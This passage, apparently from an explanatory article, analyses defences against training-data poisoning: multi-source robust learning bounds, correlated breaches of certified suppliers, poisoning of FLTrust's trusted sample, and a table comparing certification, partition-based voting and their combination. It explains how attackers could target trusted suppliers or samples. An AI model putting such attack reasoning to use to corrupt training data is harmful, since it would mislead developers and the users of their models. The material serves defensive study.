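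If a newsletter makes up 20% of all mail, an adversary who can corrupt any 10% of the examples can falsify half of the newsletter's labels in every supplier's data. If the adversary instead controls one supplier out of ten, the false examples are all in that supplier's data, and the other nine still label the newsletter consistently.

The learner measures the discrepancy between every pair of sources and keeps a source only if it is close to at least half of the others. Because most sources are honest, each source it keeps must be close to an honest one and so can do little harm. If N sources supply m examples each and a fraction ρ of the sources is corrupted, the excess error is typically of order

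1/√((1 − ρ)Nm) + ρ/√m,

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten suppliers of 10,000 examples each, two of them corrupted, this is about 0.0055, compared with 0.01 for an honest supplier that uses only its own data. Sharing data can therefore pay even when some of the partners are malicious.

Merging the data first removes this advantage. If a fifth of the sources are corrupted, any learner that merges them has, for some distributions, more than a 5% chance of an error above 3.1%, no matter how much data each source supplies. This is a strong reason to keep provenance records through to training. Adding more sources still leaves an unavoidable error at least of order ρ/m. A million web pages by a million authors are therefore much less useful than a few large datasets from known suppliers.

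The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw data from the same distribution, but real suppliers often specialise. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that when honest sources have different inputs, no learner can robustly find one rule that works for all of them. The theorem also does not account for computing time, and finding the largest disagreement over all rules can be slow.

### When a certified source fails

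Certification can create new weaknesses, such as failures that affect several suppliers at once. Suppose each of 50 parts contains one certified supplier's data, and each supplier has a 5% chance of a breach. If breaches are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about one in ten million. But if 20 of the suppliers use the same annotation company, and that company has a 5% chance of a breach, an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling 20 votes. Voting by provider should therefore count suppliers that share a contractor, a parent company or a signing system as one provider.

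A certified supplier is a more valuable target for attackers than an uncertified one. If a developer discards uncertified data, attackers gain nothing by poisoning it and have more reason to break into a certified supplier. A corruption rate estimated before the supplier was certified, such as 1%, may therefore be too low.

Giving a certified supplier's data extra weight makes such a breach more harmful. If a certified supplier provides 10% of all the data, dropping the uncertified 20% raises its share to 12.5%. Keeping everything but using this supplier's data three times raises its share to 25%. A cap on each supplier's total weight would limit the damage, but the developer would also make less use of good data.

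The worst breach is one that reaches the trusted sample, because the attacker can then make false updates score highly and honest ones score zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method, FLTrust, may fail if its trusted sample is poisoned. They suggest having employees create the sample. They also propose, but have not tested, dividing it into subsets with different levels of trust. Even a clean sample can have too much influence. When Cao and colleagues included the server's own update in the average with a full score of 1, the error on handwritten digits rose from 6% to 94% under the attack designed against FLTrust.

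### Certification, robust training and both

The FLTrust experiments on handwritten digits allow a rough comparison of trusted data, a robust algorithm, and the two combined. Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error of 21%. The trimmed mean, a robust algorithm that uses no trusted data, had an error of up to 23% under attack. FLTrust, which combines the two approaches, had an error of at most 6%. The comparison favours the combination because the trusted sample was clean by design.

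Suppose a developer trains a spam filter on a million emails, 20,000 from each of 50 certified suppliers. With certification alone, the developer checks the suppliers' signatures and trains one model on all the emails. With robust training alone, the developer divides the emails into 50 parts by content, trains a model on each part, and lets the models vote. With both, the developer checks the signatures and puts each supplier's emails in a separate part before training the models. The table shows what happens to an email whose label would win the vote 38 to 12, with ties going to that label.

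| Attack | Certification alone | Robust training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider adds 250 emails after the suppliers sign | Signature check fails | No guarantee | Signature check fails |
| Ten suppliers each sign one planted email | Checks pass, no guarantee | Answer unchanged | Answer unchanged |
| One breached supplier signs 250 planted emails | Checks pass, no guarantee | No guarantee | Answer unchanged |
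| A contractor plants emails through 20 suppliers | Checks pass, no guarantee | No guarantee beyond 13 emails | No guarantee beyond 13 suppliers |

"Answer unchanged" doesn't mean that the answer is correct. Where the result is "No guarantee", the attack may still fail. For example, a vote over parts chosen by content might resist 250 planted emails, since each model would train on only about five of them.

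The combination also helps if the developer later discovers the contractor's attack. The developer can use supplier records to identify the 20 suppliers that used the contractor. Because each of those suppliers influenced only one model, the developer can remove the 20 affected models and let the other 30 vote, without retraining anything. A developer with a single model would have to retrain it from the start.
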